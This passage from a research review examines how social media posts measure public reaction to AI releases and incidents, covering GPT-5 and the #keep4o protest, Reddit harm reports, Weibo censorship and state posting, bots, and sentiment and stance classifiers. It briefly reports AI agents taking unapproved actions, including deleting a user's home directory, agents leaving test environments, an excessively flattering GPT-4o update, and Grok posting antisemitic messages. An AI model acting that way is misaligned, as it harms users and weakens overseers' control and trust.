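| DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

To interpret the shifts, the researchers tracked recurring themes and read samples of posts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, drew so many users that its service kept failing, and many of the new posts complained of errors and downtime. Others objected to its refusals on political topics, while posts comparing it with rival models included a lot of praise. Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool, and much of the new discussion was about coding. After GPT-5, the share of posts complaining about declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share complaining about removed features rose by 6.8. Sentiment improved after GPT-5.1, mainly because fewer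 people were still complaining.

The study calls R1 its most negative outlier, but the 16-point rise has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way because the sample includes only 119 posts from before the release. The rise after ChatGPT's launch was larger, at 19.7 points, but its baseline was only 47 posts. Tweets, covered in a later section, are a better record of that launch.

### What a window says about cause

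Some of these shifts are too large to be luck. Seventeen of the 35 releases had shifts that were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. The test overstates certainty because it treats posts as independent even though the same people post repeatedly, but this hardly matters for a shift as large as GPT-5's. An existing trend doesn't explain GPT-5's shift either. OpenAI's negative share had been rising by about 0.12 points a week, which adds up to less than one point between the midpoints of consecutive 46-day windows.

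Measuring sentiment over a window of time can't separate reactions to a release from reactions to other events in those weeks. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before Claude 4.1 came out and introduced them about three weeks after, and a fault degraded the model from 28 to 31 August 2025. The complaints in the sampled posts were mostly about the limits and the fault. Google's 104-day window after Gemini 2.5 includes a replacement version of the model, a developer conference and a change to free access.

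The windows for two releases can also share posts. The window after Claude 4.1 is the window before Claude 4.5, so the same 2,695 posts make the first release look bad and the second look good. An average over a company's releases hides this overlap.

Subtracting the change at a rival company over the same dates would remove anything that affected all AI companies alike, but a suitable rival is hard to find. In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models rose by 6.4 points over almost the same weeks. Subtracting this from OpenAI's 10.3-point rise would leave about 4 points, but it would also subtract any reaction to Anthropic's own fault and usage limits.

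Even a perfect comparison between companies would not rule out a composition effect, in which sentiment changes because different people are posting. Posts about DeepSeek increased nineteenfold, so most of the people complaining about R1 had probably never posted about DeepSeek before. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and took away another model at the same time, so the window measures the reaction to both changes.

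### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested on X with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; 6% did both. Some users had named their companion and believed it could not survive on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others had built a business around how the model behaved and lost access to it without notice.

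Lai then asked why grief and inconvenience turned into a campaign about rights. Lai used word lists to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and to check whether it also demanded rights, consent or a say in decisions. Such demands appeared in 15% of posts that didn't mention lost choice and 28% of posts that did. They appeared in 16 of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai found no similar pattern for expressions of grief and betrayal.

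This fits the idea that people resist a change more when it is imposed on them. But part of the link may come from overlapping vocabulary, since writing that a choice was taken away uses much of the same language as writing about a right to choose. The word lists also missed many relevant posts.

In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the protest hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February, at a higher level than in August 2025. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 20% asked OpenAI to keep or restore the model, and 22% wanted the company to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. When people gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common was trust and emotional continuity (37%), followed by users' rights (29%)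 and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%).

GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, labelled the posts. Checks on 200 posts have so far covered the reasons but not the demands. A human coder and the majority of five language models agreed moderately to well on the six main reasons, with kappas between 0.52 and 0.80.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back. People who use a protest hashtag have mostly taken a side already, and users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post #keep4o. A few of the people who use such a hashtag also do much of the posting. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

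The posts also show how the change felt to users, which may differ from what had changed. Many users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed successive GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. The tone of a farewell post is also an unreliable guide to whom or what the user blames. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examines posts about discontinued companions, describes users who blamed outside interference but kept their affection for the companion.

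### Three years on r/ChatGPT

A general forum gives a better idea of the scale of a reaction, because people post there about other things too. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. In the week after GPT-5 came out, users posted at roughly five times the usual rate. Of 4,898 posts, 12% expressed frustration with or hatred of a version of the product, 11% objected to losing GPT-4o or control over the choice of model, and 8% were about missing conversations. At least one of these complaints appeared in 27% of posts. The rest were about other topics, including subscription prices.

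About 30% of the complaining posts involved emotional support or attachment. Dai and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's figures, which show that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. The comparison needs care because one figure is a share of complaints and the other a share of messages, and people who lose a companion are more likely to post about it than people who lose help with spreadsheets. Still, it shows that a rare use can account for a large part of a backlash.

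The researchers identified emotional attachment as a topic using a sparse autoencoder, rather than choosing it in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns a fixed set of features, here 128, and describes each text using a few of them, here four. A language model gave each feature a readable name and decided which posts it applied to. The researchers then fitted a line to each feature's frequency over time and let the line bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases.

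The trend lines for posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and posts about feeling attached to it both bent upwards on 13 May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. The method allowed a bend only on that date, so a change that began some weeks earlier, for example when OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT's memory that April, might be attributed to GPT-4o. The researchers make no formal causal claim. Each topic made up only about 2% of posts over the three years.

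Dai and colleagues also built a monitor that raises an alert when a topic grows by more than chance would explain. When they ran it on old posts, it detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The researchers already knew what had happened, so detecting a trend that nobody has spotted yet would be a better test.

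Their more mundane findings help to explain why posts about OpenAI became more negative. In January 2023, 61% of requests for help on r/ChatGPT were for guidance or instructions on using the product. By November 2025 that share had fallen to 26%, while reports of something not working as expected had grown from 17% to 32%. Questions about how to use a chatbot are neutral, while reports that it has broken are usually negative. As ChatGPT became familiar, people posted fewer of these questions but kept reporting problems. Rahimzadeh and colleagues take 86% of their OpenAI posts from the same subreddit, so much of the long shift from neutral to negative may reflect this change in what people posted rather than a growing dislike of the company's models.

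### Harms that users describe

Complaints about a product can also be reports of harm, as the grief over GPT-4o shows. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to collect reports of harm from Reddit. They started with 5.7 million posts made in 1,000 subreddits between January 2025 and June 2026, and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to select 575,000 about harm from AI. The model also created 12 categories with 47 subcategories based on the posts, and sorted the posts into them.

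User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by invented or inaccurate answers at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. A post could belong to more than one category. Many of the frustrated posts were ordinary complaints about usability, so much of the collection records customer dissatisfaction, even though posts were selected for describing harm. Because of that selection, the collection can't show how common harmful experiences are compared with good ones.

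Two subcategories grew in step with known events. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion, with spikes in August 2025 and February 2026, both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Smaller spikes followed changes at Character.AI, a companion service. Posts about runaway agents (AI systems that took actions their users had not approved) rose steeply in early 2026, as tools that could operate a user's computer became more common. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

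All these totals depend on the filter's accuracy. In a check of 100 posts, half accepted by the filter and half rejected, it had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. The precision implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't belong. The recall figure is too high, because rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one in the full collection. The check found one wrongly rejected post among the 50 rejected. If that rate held for all of the roughly five million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its true recall was closer to 0.80, but both estimates are uncertain because they rest on a single post.

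The choice of subreddits also affects the trend. Rowe and colleagues picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, then tracked them back to January 2025. Subreddits whose users worried about AI in early 2025 but later moved on were less likely to be included, which exaggerates the growth over the 18 months. The spikes are more reliable, because this selection would not create a jump in a particular week.

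### Reactions to particular incidents

All of this describes how people responded to changes in products they used or to things that happened to them. Very little work has measured how people who were not directly affected reacted to the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, posted antisemitic messages, and a day later its maker, xAI, released Grok 4. The Reddit release study therefore happens to cover the episode. The share of posts about xAI's models that were negative fell by 0.8 percentage points from the 131 days before the release to the 131 days after, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that people didn't care, because a window of more than four months would dilute a week of outrage, and 90% of the posts come from r/grok, where Grok users are likely to be overrepresented, unlike the people it insulted.

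In December 2025, xAI let users edit images with Grok, and many used it to undress or sexualise photographs of real people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image. Around 3% resulted in a sexualised picture of a real person made without consent. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The study did not measure how other users reacted to the abuse, and the Reddit release data stop in the month the feature appeared. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Rowe and colleagues mention Reddit users who said they had been targeted after an unnamed popular AI tool introduced a feature of this kind.

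Deaths linked to chatbots have led to lawsuits and new safeguards, but apparently no study has measured how the public reacted to them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) follows the case of a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, and describes what the company promised afterwards, including stronger protections for teenagers. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites a similar death as background, but it analyses general discussion of safety and overuse on r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines 2,008 Reddit posts by people describing AI use alongside severe distress.

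The closest thing to a trend comes from r/ChatGPT, where 1% of posts using the word "bot" or "chatbot" discussed chatbots' psychological effects in January 2023 and 24% did in November 2025. Dai and colleagues do not link this rise to any particular death, and they say the subject was still minor on the forum as a whole.

No study seems to have measured reactions to AI companies' own agents leaving test environments and entering other systems. Most of the runaway-agent posts on Reddit are by people whose own software did something they had not approved. These posts show what worries people who use agents at work or at home, but they provide little evidence of how the public judges a company that loses control of an agent.

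## Which posts are missing or counted too often?

Researchers see only the posts their search returned, and the platform may have deleted some posts and carried others that people were paid to write. These gaps and additions distort the results most when they depend on the opinion a post expresses. Losing half of the angry posts about a crash lowers the negative share, while losing a random half of all the posts leaves it roughly the same.

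### What a search returns

Imagine six posts from the week after the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash in Anhui, and three analysts who each search for a different term.

| Invented post | "SU7" | Hashtag | "crash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled my SU7 order. Not putting my kids in that. | found | | |
| My new SU7 arrived and it drives beautifully. | found | | |
| #Anhui expressway fire# Rest in peace, all three of you. | | found | |
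| #Anhui expressway fire# Why so little warning of the roadworks? | | found | |
| After that crash I switched off lane-keeping in my own car. | | | found |
| Lei Jun owes those families an answer. | | | |

A search for "SU7" returns posts from one customer who has turned against the car and another who may not have heard about the crash. The hashtag returns a post of mourning and a complaint about the roadworks, so an analyst who relied on it would report that nobody blamed Xiaomi. A search for "crash" returns a post from a driver who has grown wary of driver assistance in general. All three searches miss the last post, which is the plainest accusation against the company. Searching for any of the three terms would return five of the six posts, while requiring both "SU7" and "crash" would return none.

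The same search terms can also pick up different events over time. In July 2025, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, linked the deaths to new safety rules, so posts from that month may be reactions to the rules. On 13 October, a car crashed and burned in Chengdu. Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025) reported that police suspected drunk driving and that bystanders could not open the doors. The authorities did not name the model, but Chinese media reports suggested it was an SU7. A search for "SU7 crash" from March to October would therefore mix anger about driver assistance with anger about door handles.

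Where analysts search also affects which posts they find. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, a study of attitudes to data centres, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) searched all of Reddit for terms such as "data center" and "server farms" and found 966 posts in 455 subreddits. They then looked for subreddits named after the same terms and found four, which added 291 posts, almost a quarter of the total. A forum devoted to data centres probably attracts more people who work in them than a local forum where residents are discussing a planned one.

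Analysts can estimate what share of relevant posts their search terms miss by collecting some posts another way, such as reading everything in a few local forums. They can then check how many of the relevant posts contain those terms.

### What platforms let researchers collect

Good search terms don't help if the platform doesn't allow searches. Zeng, Burgess and Bruns (2015) reported in *The Challenges of Weibo for Data-Driven Digital Media Research* that Weibo had closed its search interface to the public by 2015. Researchers could still request recent public posts, up to 200 at a time, but Weibo did not document how it selected them. One estimate put the share of public posts available this way between 1.7% and 10%. Some posts with sensitive keywords were missing from this feed but still visible on their authors' pages. Anyone who wanted more had to pay Weibo or one of its 19 licensed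 resellers, only one of which served researchers outside China.

Recent studies often scrape the website instead, which introduces a delay. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of Weibo's AI summaries, collected posts under hashtags several weeks after they had trended in November 2024, when users had already deleted a small number of the posts. Papers also don't always make clear how they collected posts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in one passage of *From Individuals to Crowds* that they collected Weibo posts with a web spider, and in another that they used authorised access to Weibo's interface. These two methods can return different posts.

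In 2015, Twitter (now X) offered researchers a live feed capped at 1% of all tweets, but it ended free academic access in 2023. Researchers can still gather posts on narrow subjects, as Wu did for the GPT-4o protest. Koyama and colleagues write that Reddit was the only platform where they could collect posts in bulk. Ease of access therefore helps explain why so much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from Reddit, whether or not reactions were strongest there.

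### Silent accounts and heavy posters

Sampling accounts at random avoids the need for search terms, and this was still possible on Weibo in January 2012. Every account had a ten-digit number, so Fu and Chau (2013), in *Reality Check for the Chinese Microblog Space*, generated 365,967 such numbers at random. They found 29,998 that belonged to real accounts and downloaded those accounts' recent posts.

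In the sample, 57.4% of accounts had no posts. Of the 12,774 that did, 86.9% wrote nothing original in the week of the study. About 4.8% of the 12,774, or roughly one in fifty of all sampled accounts, wrote about 80% of the original posts.

These figures cover the week before the Chinese New Year holiday in Weibo's third year. Some of the empty accounts may have been fakes created to inflate follower counts, so the share of silent people was probably smaller than the share of silent accounts. Still, the imbalance was so large that a total based on posts could mostly reflect the views of a small minority of users.

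The sample also shows why researchers usually search by keyword anyway. It contained 8,139 original posts, so if one in 500 had concerned a particular crash, Fu and Chau would have had 16 posts to analyse. The sampling became harder to repeat when Weibo restricted access to other users' timelines, as Zeng and colleagues describe.

Trending posts are a poor substitute for a random sample because widely shared posts are rare exceptions. Other users had reposted only 202 of the 8,139 original posts, or about 2.5%.

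### What Chinese censors remove

Researchers cannot count deleted posts by looking at the ones that remain. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, including Weibo, and submitted 1,200 posts of their own during 2013. Some were about events with what they call collective action potential, such as a protest by villagers in Fujian who said officials had underpaid them for their land. Others were about ordinary political news, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. For each event, they wrote some posts supporting the government and others criticising it, and randomly assigned them to accounts.

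Censors suppressed posts about the collective action events 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about other news. Within a topic, they treated criticism and support alike. King and colleagues conclude that the censors aimed to stop people from gathering, and that criticism helped the leadership by exposing unpopular local officials.

Much of the suppression happened before anyone could see the posts. The sites' software held back 40% of the researchers' submissions for review, and 63% of those never appeared. About a quarter of the submissions were therefore never public, so no scraper could have collected them. The software relied mostly on crude keyword matching and held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that opposed it.

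If censors remove a topic regardless of opinion, the number of posts falls, but the negative share of the remaining posts may change little. A later campaign suggests that censors now consider tone as well. In September 2025, China's internet regulator announced a two-month crackdown on "maliciously inciting negative emotions", according to The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy* lists the campaign's four targets, including promoting fear and anxiety and "excessively amplifying pessimism and negativity". The regulator also announced penalties against Weibo that month, but its complaint concerned celebrity news and "undesirable" content, according to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*.

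A Weibo tracker that ran through that autumn might show the public mood improving because platforms deleted gloomy posts or because users stopped writing them. The number of posts about AI that the campaign affected is unknown. Analysts can at least mark the campaign's dates on their charts and avoid treating the period as a normal baseline.

### What officials write

The government also adds posts. In 2014, an anonymous blogger leaked two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. In the emails, staff at local agencies sent the office posts they had written under instruction while posing as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of these posts for their 2017 paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

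About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes. Almost none argued with anyone, though many observers had assumed that such writers argued with the government's critics. The posts came in bursts, often at politically sensitive moments. More than 18,000 appeared around a single festival for honouring the dead, and about 1,100 followed deadly riots in Xinjiang. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people.

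To estimate the national total, the researchers began with the 30,215 leaked posts from one year. They found 1,031 Weibo accounts in Zhanggong district that seemed to exist only for this work. Only 202 of these appeared in the leaked emails, so they scaled up the posts in proportion, to about 154,000. Applying the district's rate per internet user to Jiangxi province gave 10.65 million posts, and applying the province's rate to the whole country gave 448 million for 2013. But the researchers used different counts of Jiangxi's internet users in the two steps, about 20 million in the first and 14.7 million in the second. With the same count in both, the national total would be about 328 million. The estimate also depends on Zhanggong being typical, which can't be established from one leak. To check whether they could recognise such accounts elsewhere, the researchers messaged suspected government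 writers around China and asked about their experience of guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59% said they had some, compared with 57% of writers known from the leak and 19% of a group chosen to exclude such writers.

The paper also states that the government wrote one in 178 posts on commercial sites. That ratio appears to compare all 448 million government posts with the roughly 80 billion posts on commercial sites, even though more than half of the 448 million went to government sites. With the paper's own figure of 212 million government posts on commercial sites, the share is about one in 380. Either average is a poor guide to a particular day, because the government's posts came in bursts.

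### If the company is a national champion

Suppose a Baidu robotaxi kills a pedestrian. Based on the evidence from 2013 and 2014, most angry posts about the company would stay online as long as people did nothing beyond posting. If taxi drivers then gathered outside Baidu's depot, censors would probably remove posts about the gathering, including those that defended Baidu, so a researcher's collection of posts could shrink as the dispute grew. Officials would probably post to celebrate something unrelated. A search for the robotaxi's name would miss these posts, although they might push the crash down the trending list.

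The wave of posts about Apollo Go in July 2024 fits part of this account. Wang and colleagues' model labelled a third of the posts negative, so plenty of criticism of a prominent Chinese AI product stayed online even while taxi drivers' jobs were at stake. Nobody knows how many posts were missing. The government may protect AI companies more now than it protected other companies a decade ago, since it has made AI a national priority. The experiment and the leaked emails don't show whether it does, because both concern politics rather than companies' reputations.

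### Paid commenters, bots and language models

A company in trouble can pay people to post in its favor. King and colleagues call these commenters the "water army" and distinguish them from the government's writers. The water army's posts are more likely than the government's to distort a tracker of AI incidents, because praise for a product usually names it and so matches the retrieval terms.

A relatively small number of paid posts can shift net sentiment. In the earlier robotaxi example, 200 of 1,000 posts were positive and 550 were negative. If the operator bought 100 favourable posts, net sentiment would rise from −35 points to −23.

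Estimates of how common fake accounts are depend on detectors, and small error rates can badly distort these estimates when most accounts are real. Suppose 100 of 2,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but also flags 5% of the people. It flags 90 bots and 95 people, so the analyst would report that 9% of accounts are bots when the true figure is 5%. Deleting the flagged accounts would remove more people than bots. Those people may well be the ones who post often or repeat slogans, so removing them would also skew the remaining opinions.

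Developers also need examples of known fakes to train and test a detector, and people are bad at spotting them. King and colleagues examined posts by users whom others had accused of working for the government. About 65% of these posts taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, and 5% were cheerleading. The leaked posts, which government writers had produced, showed almost the reverse pattern, with mostly cheerleading and little taunting or arguing. A detector trained on the public's accusations would have learned to flag sincere nationalists and ignore the government's writers. The leaked posts also showed no sign of automation, so software that looks for machine-like behaviour would have missed them too.

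Language models make it easier to write varied, convincing posts. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, on a single graphics card, to write the comment that a particular Weibo user might make about a news story. An off-the-shelf model tended to sound too optimistic and politically correct, while the trained one could imitate a user's bluntness and sarcasm. Three human judges gave its imitations only about 4 out of 10 on average, but they were comparing each comment with a specific person's writing. A planted post only has to read as if some real person wrote it.

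Machine-written text isn't always deceptive. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint still holds the opinion in it, so deleting every post that a model helped write would discard real views. Grok openly replies to users on X from its own account. An analyst studying public reaction to the antisemitic messages Grok posted in July 2025 would have to exclude that account, or its posts would count as part of the reaction.

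### The platform's own figures

Some platforms now publish their own summaries of what users think. In 2024, Weibo began adding AI-written summaries to trending hashtags, each based on a selection of the posts. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* tested whether the summaries matched the posts, using 2,421 hashtags and 644,485 posts. A classifier scored the sentiment of each text on a scale that typically runs from −2 to +2. The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the posts Weibo's system selected, and 1.04 for the summaries.

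The selection therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.65-point gap, and the writing of the summary for the other 0.59. The researchers noticed that the system seemed to favour influential users, including verified institutional accounts, which may explain the 0.06. Some of the 0.59 could come from the measurement, because a classifier may score a summary's polished prose as more positive than a blunt post with the same opinion, much as VADER gave positive scores to most records of AI incidents. Asking people to compare summaries with posts would show how much of the gap is real. About 29% of the Weibo summaries in the study's second analysis were still negative, judging by the sample sizes.

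That second analysis tested whether the summaries affected users by comparing how the tone of posts changed under hashtags with and without them. It found no significant difference. At the time, users had to scroll down and click to read a summary, so a more prominent version might have more influence. Even so, an analyst who used the summaries as a quick guide to opinion would probably think the public was happier than its posts suggest.

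Weibo also publishes emotion scores for some topics, and Zhang and colleagues used them to build a dataset called SentiWeibo. For 53 hashtags, they recorded Weibo's breakdown of posts into seven emotions, such as happy, angry and disgusted. They treated these figures as correct and judged their model by how closely its predictions matched them.

A close match shows that a model can reproduce Weibo's figures, but those figures could be wrong. The paper doesn't explain how Weibo calculates them, which posts it includes, or whether anyone has checked the figures against human labels. If Weibo's software mistakes sarcasm for happiness, a model that recognises sarcasm will get a worse score. The researchers removed mainstream media posts from their sample, but Weibo may have counted them. Hand-labelling a random sample of posts under a few of the hashtags would provide an independent test.

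### When comments count as votes

Analysts sometimes weight posts by the likes or comments they receive, reasoning that a popular post reflects the views of more people. The data-centre study shows how much this weighting can change the result. After filtering, Koyama and colleagues had 798 Reddit posts with 102,328 comments. They used a language model to label each post as against data-centre development, for it, or neither.

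| Label of post | Posts | Share of posts | Comments | Share of comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 246 | 31% | 43,946 | 43% | 179 |
| In favour | 96 | 12% | 5,154 | 5% | 54 |
| Neither | 456 | 57% | 53,228 | 52% | 117 |

The share in favour minus the share against is −19 points if each post counts once and −38 if each comment does. The second figure counts every comment as agreeing with the post above it, because the model labelled only the posts. But people also comment to object, to joke or to correct a mistake. Weighting by comments would count one well-received comment under an opposed post as opposition, although it described evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water, as the most environmentally friendly way to remove heat.

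Opposed posts received more upvotes overall, but the ratio of upvotes to downvotes did not differ significantly between the groups, so opposed posts seem to have drawn more attention but not necessarily more agreement. The comparison also leaves out posts with no comments and short posts with little engagement, because the filtering had removed them.

The labels also have weaknesses. Under the study's rules, a news report that a town had rejected a data centre counted as opposition, even if the person who shared it had no opinion. When the researchers sorted the 96 favourable posts by theme, they kept only 12, because the rest fitted no theme or seemed to have the wrong label. Support may therefore have been rarer than 12%, and some of the posts counted as opposition only shared news.

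Engagement can also change which objections seem most important. The largest group of opposed posts (43%) was about water and electricity. But seven posts that mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a pause in construction, received almost 60,000 votes and comments in total. None of the five phrases with the most engagement in opposed posts used the leading words of the water and electricity group. An official who read only the most popular posts would learn that people wanted a pause but could easily miss their concerns about water and electricity.

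Koyama and colleagues also report that the gap between opposition and support widened over 86 weeks. They measured the gap by subtracting the number of favourable posts from the number of opposed ones, and did the same for comments. This gap can widen just because people post more. If opposed posts rise from 30 to 60 a week and favourable posts rise from 10 to 20, the gap doubles from 20 to 40, even though the ratio of opposed to favourable posts is still three to one.

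## Where do classifiers misread posts about AI?

Even after an analyst has found the right posts and removed the paid ones, the classifier may mislabel the rest. Most trackers label a post's tone, which is often a poor guide to the writer's opinion of an AI system.

### When tone misleads

After a fatal crash in a car with driver assistance, someone might write, "Three people who never made it home. I keep thinking about their mothers." A tone classifier would probably label the post negative, and a tracker of attitudes to driver assistance would count it as opposition. But the writer is mourning and has taken no position on the technology. People mostly post such messages just after a death, so counting them as opposition exaggerates the backlash in the days the analyst most wants to measure.

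Angry posts can express affection for a model. A user might write, "You deleted the only model that ever got my jokes. Disgusting." A classifier would probably label this negative, but the user is angry with the company because they liked the model. Many posts in the GPT-4o protest were of this kind. If a tracker counts them as dislike of the model, a well-loved model will get a worse score when it is withdrawn than one nobody cared about.

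Praise can mislead classifiers too. A classifier would probably label "Brilliant speech. So glad somebody finally said we should stop building these things" as positive, although its author wants AI development to stop. If the post were only "Brilliant speech," readers couldn't tell what its author thinks of AI.

A post's negative tone doesn't show whom it blames. "The car told him to hold the wheel and he still wasn't looking. Idiot" blames the driver and partly defends the car, while "Who let them call this smart driving?" blames the company's marketing or the regulator that allowed it. If half the posts about a crash are negative and most of those blame the driver, the carmaker faces less criticism than a sentiment chart suggests.

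Sarcasm can reverse the label. A classifier would probably label "A full two seconds' warning before the wall. Truly the future of driving" as positive because it contains no negative word. Readers have to know that two seconds is too little warning to recognize the post as an attack on the car. A classifier could also easily label "Awful car. Parks better than I do and never lets me forget it" as negative, although it is a compliment.

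Classifiers can also misread posts that repeat someone else's words. A classifier would probably label "City council rejects robotaxi permit", posted with a link, as negative, though the post only passes on the news. It would probably label a founder's boast that "our system is ten times safer than a human", posted without comment, as positive, but the poster could be a fan or someone mocking the founder after a crash, and the post alone isn't enough to tell which.

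Coding rules can cause this error. Koyama and colleagues, for example, counted news of rejected data centres as opposition. A more cautious rule would label most shared news neutral, but this can make even committed groups look indifferent. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) notes that neutral texts dominate political collections, even those from activist sources, because so many posts report events.

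Nicknames and emoji on Weibo can also mislead classifiers. The Chinese name of Baidu's robotaxi service means roughly "radish, run fast", so people call the cars radishes. Someone might write "The radish is blocking the junction again" and add Weibo's plain smiling face, which many Chinese users, especially younger ones, use to express contempt. A classifier that reads the smile literally might label the post positive, when it is a complaint about a robotaxi. A dog's-head emoji usually means that the writer is joking.

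Users also replace sensitive words with others that sound similar. In an old Chinese example, "river crab" stands in for "harmony", itself a euphemism for censorship. A classifier might label "My post about the crash got river-crabbed" as neutral, or filter it out as a post about seafood. The post complains about censorship and gives no opinion of the car.

No one seems to have published a test of current language models on Weibo slang and emoji in posts about AI. The closest evidence is on sarcasm in speech. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 0.75 on Chinese recordings and 0.73 on English ones, for a system that combined the words with the speaker's voice and face. Written posts lack both voice and face, though emoji may make up for some of the loss.

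### Stance toward what?

Most of these mistakes come from labelling a text without specifying the target of the opinion. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) gives the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which is sad in tone but favourable to Clinton. A classifier can't determine whether it also expresses a stance toward Donald Trump until someone names him as the target.

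Tone is still useful in some settings. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) found a strong correlation between sentiment and stance in two standard collections of tweets. Supporters of a politician or cause mostly wrote positively, and opponents mostly wrote negatively.

The link between tone and stance can almost vanish when everyone is arguing about something terrible. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026) labelled 2.7 million Reddit comments on the war between Israel and Hamas as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. Both sides were negative on average, and their tone differed by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, too little for a tone classifier to tell them apart. A fatal AI incident may be more like this than like an election, since people who defend the technology will also write about the deaths.

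A post can take different stances toward different targets, so naming one target is not always enough. According to *Directed Social Regard* (2026), most stance models need the target in advance and don't allow several stances in one text. They would handle "The driver was a fool, but the company sold him a fantasy" badly. Labelling stance toward each target separately helps, but only for targets the analyst has listed. If people start blaming the company that painted the road markings, the model will miss it until someone adds that company.

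### What mathematicians liked and disliked

*AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (Uchiba and Miyazaki, 2026) is the fullest attempt to solve this problem in posts about AI. Mastodon is a social network that resembles Twitter but runs on many independent servers. The researchers used the public directories of two servers to select 1,002 accounts whose profiles mentioned mathematical research or current study. Of these, 272 had public posts from January to September 2026, with a total of 24,920 posts. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified 1,191 posts from 101 accounts as being about AI for mathematics.

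The model then split each of these posts into judgements, each consisting of a target, an aspect of that target, and the author's stance on that aspect. Suppose a mathematician writes, "The proof is right and the main idea is lovely, but they barely mention the people whose lemma it rests on, and the press release is embarrassing." This method gives four judgements, whereas a tone classifier would assign one label to the whole post.

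| Target | Aspect | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| The proof | Correctness | Positive |
| The proof | Mathematical contribution | Positive |
| The proof | Credit for earlier work | Negative |
| The press release | How it reports the work | Negative |

The rules address several of the misreadings above. Sharing something, asking a question or quoting without endorsement does not count as a stance. Praise for a declaration that criticises AI counts as approval of the declaration. The model had to quote the post to support each judgement. It also saw up to two earlier posts in the conversation, when available. A separate run then checked the draft labels against the text.

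The researchers sorted aspects into groups and compared two of them. One covered technical quality and usefulness, including correctness and ease of use. The other covered credit, disclosure and the arrangements for checking results. For each account, they calculated the share of its judgements in each group that included criticism. Among the 38 accounts that had judged both, this share averaged 19.4 percentage points higher for credit, disclosure and checking (95% interval 3.8 to 35.1). Nineteen accounts were more critical of credit, disclosure and checking, eight of technical quality and usefulness, and eleven showed no difference.

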